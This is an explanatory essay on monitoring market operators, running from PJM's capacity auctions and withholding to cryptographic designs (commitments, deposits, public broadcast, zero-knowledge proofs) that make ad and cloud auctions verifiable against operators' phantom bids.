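A price cap set too high does little to restrain sellers. The monitor found that the results of the capacity auction for 2022/23 were not competitive, according to RTO Insider's *Monitoring Analytics*. Sellers in that auction could offer at any price up to a default cap, which the monitor had already criticized as too high. FERC, the federal energy regulator, replaced the default cap with a review of each plant's costs. In *Vistra Corp. v. FERC*, a federal appeals court upheld that decision against plant owners who wanted a recalculated default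 cap instead.

Owners of most existing plants have to offer them in PJM's capacity auction, but wind, solar and storage were exempt. PJM (2025) told New Jersey legislators that owners of exempt plants had 11,689 megawatts of capacity for the 2025/26 auction and did not offer 1,444 megawatts, or about 12 percent. To screen for abuse, PJM suggested asking whether keeping a plant out of the auction made sense for that plant on its own, and whether doing so benefited the rest of the owner's portfolio.

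Suppose an owner has a 100-megawatt solar farm and 1,000 megawatts of gas plants. If it offers everything, the price is 200 per megawatt per day and it earns 220,000 a day. If it leaves out the solar farm, the price rises to 230 and it earns 230,000. Leaving out the solar farm forfeits the 20,000 a day it would have earned, so only the gas plants' higher earnings explain the decision. An owner with only a solar farm might stay out because it fears penalties for failing to deliver on a cloudy day.

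PJM said it did not know of any such case that the monitor had referred to FERC's enforcement office. The missing megawatts therefore do not amount to a finding of withholding. PJM still thought the risk serious enough to propose, in a filing to FERC, ending the exemption starting with the auction for 2026/27 (PJM, 2024).

The monitor also watches PJM. When PJM's staff expect a difficult day, they sometimes schedule plants before the day-ahead market opens. In *Offer Capping for Resources Scheduled Prior to the Day Ahead Energy Market* (2025), the monitor objects that this process lacks transparency, including about which offers PJM uses to choose the plants. Owners can also update their offers after PJM has scheduled their plants, when they already know PJM needs them.

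### What ad and cloud markets lack

PJM could count 1,444 missing megawatts because electricity capacity is public and measurable. Owners register their plants, the government publishes the plants' sizes, and meters record their output. Only Amazon knows how many machines it has, so when it refuses a request for a spot machine, outsiders can't tell whether it has run out, is saving machines for on-demand customers, or is withholding them.

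An inspector could count a cloud company's machines, and the company could publish the total. But the inspector would also need a rule for how many machines the company may keep in reserve. Even electricity monitors struggle with plants whose owners say they are off because of a breakdown.

Withheld supply is even harder to measure in search advertising than in electricity. Megawatts are largely interchangeable, but an ad at the top of the page is worth more than one at the bottom, and Google decides how many ads to show for each search. Showing fewer ads might be withholding, or it might be good for the person searching.

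PJM's other tools don't transfer well to Google's search pages either. The supplier test would provide no new information, since Google supplies every slot. An offer cap based on running costs works for a gas plant because its fuel has a market price. Displaying one more ad costs Google almost nothing, so the same cap would nearly ban it from charging for ads.

### From a pattern to proof

Even with all the records, an auditor cannot establish for certain what prices an honest market would have produced. Monitoring Analytics, which had detailed records of the 2025/26 capacity auction, reran it under different rules, including a duty to offer the exempt plants. In *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), it stressed that such results are not predictions for the following auction. PJM, which also had detailed records, had disputed an earlier part of this work (2024),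 saying that changes Monitoring Analytics had recommended less than a year before would have pushed the price to its maximum everywhere.

Auditing also takes continual work, because ad auctions keep changing. The tests by Feng and colleagues assume that the rules and the competition stay stable. An operator that changes its formula during a test can make the result less clear, and one that recognizes a tester can treat that tester honestly and overcharge everyone else. A code review in July is weak evidence of how the auctions ran in August unless the operator must keep every version and record which one priced each sale. Even reading the code may not be enough. *Challenges in Online Ad Marketplaces*, a survey of research at Meta, describes systems that have become too large for people to verify by hand.

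Whoever pays the auditor may influence what it finds. PJM's monitor used to be a department of PJM. In 2007 its head, Joseph Bowring, told FERC that PJM's managers had interfered with his work, and a settlement led to the separate company that monitors PJM today. PJM's customers still fund the monitor under a contract with PJM. According to RTO Insider, FERC has since confirmed that the monitor may file complaints against PJM over the rules on fuel costs, and dismissed concerns about a conflict of interest. Google's monitor will face a similar problem if it has to rely on Google's engineers to explain the system.

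Statistics rarely reveal intent. A score of 0.5 shows that prices follow bids, but the cause could be a deliberate overcharge, a programming error or software that learned that higher prices raise revenue. FERC must show intent, or at least recklessness, to punish market manipulation, but the offer cap applies to any supplier that fails the test, whatever its intent. American consumer protection law doesn't require proof of intent to deceive either. If an operator has publicly promised that winners pay the second-highest bid, a regulator with the logs can check that promise using only the bids and the bill. Google's looser promise about search ads is harder to check because Google sets the scores used to calculate each price.

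## Can cryptography prove that the auction was run as promised?

An outside auditor needs every bidder's records to expose a false second bid, and an inspector with the operator's logs has to trust that nobody altered them. Cryptography can ease both problems by making everyone commit to their bids before anyone can read them, in a form that all the bidders can check afterwards.

### A bid that can be opened but not changed

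The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope left on the table. A bidder puts its bid and a random number, called a pad, into a formula and publishes the result. Nobody can work out the bid from it. Later the bidder opens the commitment by revealing the bid and the pad, and anyone can rerun the formula to check that it gives the published result.

In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, Ferreira and Weinberg give the Pedersen scheme as an example. In a version with small numbers, the published number is the remainder when 2^bid × 3^pad is divided by 23. A bid of 6 with a pad of 4 gives 64 × 81 = 5,184, which leaves a remainder of 9. A bid of 10 with a pad of 9 also leaves 9. Every bid from 0 to 10 has exactly one pad from 0 to 10 that produces 9, so the published 9 reveals nothing about the bid.

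With numbers this small, a bidder that committed to 6 could find the other pad and claim to have bid 10. Real systems use numbers so large that finding a second pad would take any known computer impossibly long. A powerful enough computer could still do it, but this protection only has to last until the bids are open. No amount of computing power can recover the bid from the commitment.

A commitment also has to resist copying. In the small version, multiplying a commitment by 12 lowers the bid inside it by 1, because 2 × 12 leaves a remainder of 1, which cancels one doubling. An operator could therefore turn a bidder's commitment to 10 into its own valid commitment to 9 without knowing the bid. Once the bidder revealed its bid and pad, the operator could open its own commitment and charge the bidder 9 instead of 6. Cryptographers call a scheme that prevents this non-malleable, and adding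 suitable digital signatures gives the Pedersen scheme this property.

### Two rounds and a deposit

Ferreira and Weinberg use commitments to run a second-price auction in two rounds:

1. Each bidder sends the operator a commitment to its bid and puts up a deposit.
2. The operator sends all the commitments to every bidder.
3. Each bidder opens its commitment.
4. The operator forwards all the opened bids to every bidder. The highest opened bid wins at the second-highest, or at the reserve price if that is higher. Anyone who has not opened a commitment forfeits the deposit to the winner.

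Each bidder can now recompute the price. To charge 9.99, the operator needs an opened commitment to 9.99, so it has to invent a bidder and commit to that bid before it knows any of the real ones. If it had to open every commitment, the fake bid would act as a reserve price that the operator chose without knowing the real bids. The auction already uses the best reserve price, so the operator would gain nothing.

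But nobody can force a bidder to open a commitment. A real bidder may lose its connection, and the sale has to go on without it. If the auction stopped whenever a bid went unopened, anyone could block a sale by bidding and disappearing, and if it started again, the operator would already have read some of the bids. The rules therefore treat an unopened bid as zero, which lets the operator commit to many phantom bids and decide later which ones to open.

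Suppose the real bids are 10 and 6, there is no reserve price, and the operator has planted phantom bids of 9 and 11. Once it sees the real bids, it opens the 9 and abandons the 11. The winner pays 9 instead of 6, so the operator gains 3. If the top real bid had been 12, the operator would have opened both and charged 11. Without deposits, it could plant a phantom bid at every cent up to 20 and open only those below the top real bid. With a top real bid of 10, the winner would again pay 9.99.

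If the operator forfeits a deposit by abandoning the bid of 11, this attack loses money whenever the deposit is more than 3. The forfeited deposit has to go to the winner, or at least out of the operator's reach, since otherwise the operator would be paying itself.

The design avoids the trilemma because it uses two rounds and assumes that the operator cannot break the commitments. Bidders can still do no better than to bid their true value.

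### Why the deposit depends on what bidders might pay

The operator has to plant its phantom bids before it knows the real ones, so the deposit must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. In the 0-to-20 example with a single bidder and the best reserve price of 10, suppose the deposit is 4 and the operator plants a phantom bid of 13. With probability 7/20, the bidder's value is above 13, and the operator opens the phantom bid and earns 3 more. With probability 3/20, the value is between 10 and 13, and the operator abandons the phantom bid and loses 4. On average, the operator gains 0.45 per auction by cheating.

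If the deposit is 10, the same trick loses 0.45 on average. With any smaller deposit, some phantom bid just above the reserve price is profitable, so in this example the deposit has to equal the best reserve price. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a deposit of this size is enough, for any number of bidders, whenever the distribution of values has a thin tail, meaning roughly that very high values become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution.

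When very high values are more common, the operator can place its phantom bids so high that it rarely has to abandon one. Ferreira and Weinberg work out the worst case, in which the chance that the bidder's value exceeds x is 1/x for any x above 1. An honest seller then earns 1 on average at any price above 1. At a price of 900, for example, it makes a sale in about one auction out of 900.

Suppose the deposit is 100 and the operator plants phantom bids of 900, 8,100 and 72,900. If the bidder's value is below 900, the operator opens all three, sells nothing and loses no deposit. If the value is higher, the operator opens only the phantom bids below it and charges the highest of those. Each phantom bid brings in almost as much as a separate reserve price would. On average, the operator collects about 2.78 from the bidder and forfeits about 0.21 in deposits, which leaves it with more than twice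 what it would earn by running the auction honestly. Raising the deposit doesn't help, because the operator can raise the phantom bids in proportion.

No real bidder has unlimited money, and if everyone knows the highest value a bidder could have, a deposit larger than that always works. But that deposit could be many times the item's normal price, and honest bidders have to put it up too. Even the deposit of 10 in the 0-to-20 example equals the average bidder's value for the item, and a bidder whose connection fails at the wrong moment loses the deposit.

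Setting the deposit also requires knowing the distribution of values. The operator usually has the best data on what its customers will pay, and it would profit from a deposit that is too small.

### Making sure that every bidder sees the same thing

In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, all messages pass through the operator, so it can give bidders different information. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024) describes how an operator could exploit this. The operator hides bidder A from bidder B, asks A to open its commitment first, and learns that A bid 6. It then shows B a commitment from an invented rival, containing a bid of 7. B cannot tell that A exists or that the operator chose 7 after seeing a real bid.

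This trick is unprofitable if values have a thin tail and the deposit is large enough. If the tail is somewhat heavier, the operator may still gain however large the deposit is, but a large deposit can keep the gain very small.

Chitra and colleagues prevent the trick by having bidders post their commitments, and later their bids, on a public channel such as a blockchain. The operator can still add invented bidders, but it can't delete, delay or change anyone's message, and it can't add a commitment after bidders start revealing their bids. With large enough deposits, the auction is also fully credible for the somewhat heavier tails, though it still fails for some of the heaviest.

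The necessary deposits can be very large. Suppose a bidder's value is four times as rare each time it doubles. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) uses a formula from Chitra and colleagues to calculate a safe deposit. For an auction with ten such bidders, the formula gives 80 times the best reserve price. If the distribution of values has a thin tail, meaning that very high values are much rarer, a deposit equal to the best reserve price is enough. The formula can overstate the necessary deposit, but solving the paper's underlying condition for the ten-bidder case still gives about 78 times the reserve price.

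Another design, by Meryem Essaidi, Ferreira and Weinberg, works for every distribution by combining commitments with a rising price. Bidders first commit to their bids. The price then rises in large steps, perhaps doubling each time, and bidders who want to stay in add to their deposits. When the last bidders drop out between, say, 20 and 40, they open their commitments, and the opened bids determine the winner and the price. A phantom bid becomes more expensive to abandon the longer it stays in, so the operator can't cheaply use one to see how high the real bidders will go. The disadvantage is that nobody can know in advance how many rounds the sale will take.

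### Several items, and where deposits stop working

With several items for sale, the operator can also lie about how much it has. If it owns two machines, it can announce three, as long as one of its invented bidders wins the third. Ganesh and Zhang show that deposits can still make honesty the operator's best policy when the rule for who can win together is a matroid, meaning that if one permitted group of winners is larger than another, some member of the larger group can always join the smaller one. Sales of identical machines to customers who each want one meet this condition, as do sales with a separate quota for each region.

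When values have thin tails, Ganesh and Zhang show that a deposit equal to the highest of the bidders' best reserve prices is enough, as with a single item, and that a smaller deposit is not enough in general. These results assume a public channel. If the operator talks to bidders privately, abandoning a single phantom bid can free machines for two real customers who do not know about each other, so the operator forfeits one deposit but gains two sales. In that case, multiplying the deposit by the number of items is enough.

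The operator in this model also has no reason to understate its supply, even though nobody counts its machines. The auction already uses the reserve prices that earn the most on average, so hiding a machine could not raise the operator's average revenue.

Ganesh and Zhang prove that no deposit is large enough in general if the items do not form a matroid. Suppose, for example, that a page can carry either two half-page ads or one full-page ad. This is not a matroid, because neither half-page advertiser can be added to a full-page one. The only real advertiser wants the left half, and its value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which the best reserve price is also 1. The deposit is 5. The operator invents two bidders, one that bids 7 for the right half and one that bids 7 for the full page.

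If the real advertiser bids 8 and the operator opens both phantom bids, the two half-page ads beat the full-page ad by 15 to 7, and the advertiser pays only the reserve price of 1. If the operator instead abandons the phantom bid for the right half, the advertiser has to beat the full-page bid alone and pays 7. The operator forfeits its deposit of 5 and keeps 2, twice what it would have earned honestly. If the real bid is below 7, the operator opens both phantom bids and loses nothing. Raising the deposit to 50 would not stop this, because the operator could do the same with phantom bids of 52.

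This is a serious limitation for search and display advertising, where ads of different sizes compete for the same space. It also affects cloud computing whenever some customers want one machine and others will accept only a whole group.

### A fixed list of participants

Deposits make phantom bidders expensive. Lovén and colleagues instead propose keeping them out, in an ascending auction for shared computing capacity. Before the sale, the operator publishes a fixed list of participants, each with a key for signing messages. During the sale, it announces the rising price on a channel everybody can read. Bidders post signed messages on the same channel to say whether they are staying in or dropping out, so the operator never relays a bid. The operator also publishes the capacity figures it uses at each step, with a proof that they match a description of the network it committed to beforehand.

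Everyone can then recompute who gets what and at what price. In the example with two machines and bids of 10, 8 and 3, all participants see the third bidder drop out at 3, leaving two bidders for two machines. If the operator tries to charge 5, both winners know the auction should have stopped at 3.

Lovén and colleagues tested the checks in 1,200 simulated rounds against six kinds of tampering, including quoting different prices to different bidders, misreporting who was still in, and forging a listed bidder's message. The checks caught each kind in every round where it occurred and raised no false alarms in the honest rounds. When the researchers removed only the check against the list of participants, a phantom bidder passed every remaining check in all 1,200 rounds and brought in an average of 0.142 per round, in a market where no task was worth more than 1.

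The phantom got through because its messages were otherwise valid. The prices were consistent, the arithmetic was right, and someone had really sent the bid. The scheme therefore depends on who compiles the list. Lovén and colleagues require that the list include nobody connected with the operator, but no signature can prove that. A company that the operator secretly controls could register like anyone else, and Lovén and colleagues leave that kind of collusion outside the paper's scope.

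A fixed list suits a market with a few dozen known customers better than one that anyone can join in minutes. An open market has to rely on deposits, which work even when nobody knows who the bidders are.

### Proofs that keep the bids secret

The auctions with deposits show every bid to every bidder. Many bidders would object to this, and it also lets the operator use their true values to set reserve prices in later sales.

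A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so it can be used to check an auction without publishing the bids. A simple technique with a similar aim uses a hash function, which scrambles a number in a way that is easy to do and practically impossible to undo. Suppose bids are whole numbers up to 20. A bidder that bids 4 picks a secret number, scrambles it 16 times (20 minus 4), and publishes the result. The item then sells for 6. To show that it bid no more than 6, the bidder hands over its secret number scrambled twice (6 minus 4). Anyone can scramble this 14 more times (20 minus 6) and check that it matches the published result, without learning that the bid was 4. A bidder that had bid 7 would have scrambled its number only 13 times, and would have to undo a scrambling to pass the test.

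In 2013, Sebastian Angel and Michael Walfish built VEX, a system for making ad exchanges' auctions verifiable. It relies on cryptographic steps that take little computation, because an exchange has only a fraction of a second to sell a slot.

In *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski go further and keep the rules secret. The operator commits to its rules before the sale. Without publishing them, it can then prove that they have a certain property, such as being strategyproof, and later that the result followed from them. This would settle whether a seller chose its secret reserve price before or after reading the bids. If the seller committed to a reserve of 7, it can open the commitment when the item sells. If no bid reaches the reserve, the seller can prove that without revealing the figure.

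A search engine could similarly commit to its pricing formula and prove that each price came from it. Advertisers would not learn the formula, but they would notice whenever the company replaced its commitment, even for small adjustments that now look like ordinary fluctuations.

Secure hardware is a faster way to get the same kind of assurance. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, then sign a certificate stating which program ran. Lovén and colleagues suggest this as one way to verify the capacity figures in their auction. It could also address a concern Jay Friedman raised at the hearings on Google's ad business, that Google might not be running the code it published.

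But the operator usually owns the machine and can open the case. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that sign such certificates on Intel processors. An operator with those keys could certify a program it never ran. Secure hardware therefore protects bidders best when someone other than the operator keeps the machine.

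### What has run in practice

The best-known commercial use of this kind of cryptography is a Danish market for sugar beet contracts, which Chung and colleagues cite. In 2008 about 1,200 farmers traded the right to supply beets to Danisco, the only sugar producer in Denmark. A farmer's bids would have shown Danisco how profitable the farm was, and Danisco could have used that information in later negotiations. The farmers therefore split each bid into encrypted shares for three computers, run separately by Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers. The computers worked out the market price together, but none of them could read a bid on its own.

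This method, called secure multi-party computation, protects privacy as long as the parties don't pool their shares. It does not stop phantom bids, because the computers process invented bids the same way as real ones. This was less of a concern in Denmark, where the farmers were known and held existing contracts. In an open online market, an operator can create thousands of fake bidders, which also defeats protocols that need most participants to be honest.

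The Ethereum Name Service, which sells names on the Ethereum blockchain, ran an auction much like Ferreira and Weinberg's between 2017 and 2019. Bidders committed to their bids over three days and revealed them over the next two. The winner paid the second-highest bid, and bidders who did not reveal a bid lost their deposit on it. The auction shows that the public can use commitments and deposits. It is little help in studying conflicts of interest, though, because the winner's payment was locked up while they held the name instead of going to a seller, so nobody earned more from a higher price.

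Five days is far too long to take to sell an ad slot. Lovén and colleagues recommend the deposit-based blockchain version only for sales settled in batches, and think a broadcast scheme could serve markets that clear in under 200 milliseconds. The number of messages is another obstacle. If each of 1,000 bidders receives every other bidder's commitment, the operator has to deliver about a million messages for one sale.

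Chung and colleagues reduce this overhead with a protocol in which the platform's work grows roughly in line with the number of bidders, and each bidder's work hardly grows. Only a small message has to go on the blockchain. The protocol also uses timed commitments, which anyone can force open with a long enough computation, so an operator cannot withdraw a phantom bid by refusing to open it. Chung and colleagues think timed commitments might also replace deposits in the earlier auctions. Chitra and colleagues are less keen, because forcing them open takes time and rests on stronger assumptions.

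Chung and colleagues also find that if bidding one's true value is always best, and the platform gains nothing by teaming up with a single buyer, then the platform's fee cannot depend on the sale's revenue. An exchange that keeps 20 percent of each sale therefore cannot meet both conditions, however good its cryptography.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A cryptographic proof can show that the operator calculated the price correctly from the figures it used, but not that those figures were true. If an operator with two machines declares only one, every step in the public record will still be correct for a sale of one machine. Lovén and colleagues prove that their broadcast scheme does not remove the motive to withhold capacity. Ganesh and Zhang's auction avoids the problem only because its reserve prices already restrict sales as much as the seller could want. If a regulator required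 the operator to sell all its spare capacity without such a reserve, someone would still have to verify how many machines it had.

Search ads have the same weakness because their prices depend on Google's predictions of how often people will click. In the earlier squashing example, Google could prove that advertiser A's price of 3.60 follows from its rival's click rate of 3, but not that 3 was an honest prediction.

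Proofs also can't establish that bidders are independent of the operator. Chung and colleagues show that no auction in which buyers do best by bidding truthfully can withstand a platform that colludes with two of them, even with a public channel and any cryptography. Instead of inventing buyers, the operator could recruit real ones, with genuine identities and signatures, and share the proceeds with them.

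Cryptography can enforce a price within one sale, but the operator still knows the bids it has read and can use them once the sale is over. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) assumes that the operator cannot commit to anything, even to charging no more than the winner bid. In the first-price version of the 0-to-20 example, where both bidders offer half their value, the operator can infer from a winning bid of 5 that the item is worth 10 to the winner. It can then ignore the bid and offer the item for 10. If bidders expect this, they have no reason to reveal their values in their bids. For a single bidder, the paper finds that a fixed price of 10, regardless of what the bidder says, holds up without any commitment.

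The rules may be unfair. The retail site that secretly gives its own toaster a bonus of 2 over a merchant's could commit to that formula and prove that it applied it correctly to every sale. If the formula stayed secret, the merchant would have a mathematical guarantee that the site had followed its rules, but would still lose the sale to a more expensive toaster. The merchant could ask the site to prove that the formula ignores who owns the goods, but only a law or a contract could make the site agree.
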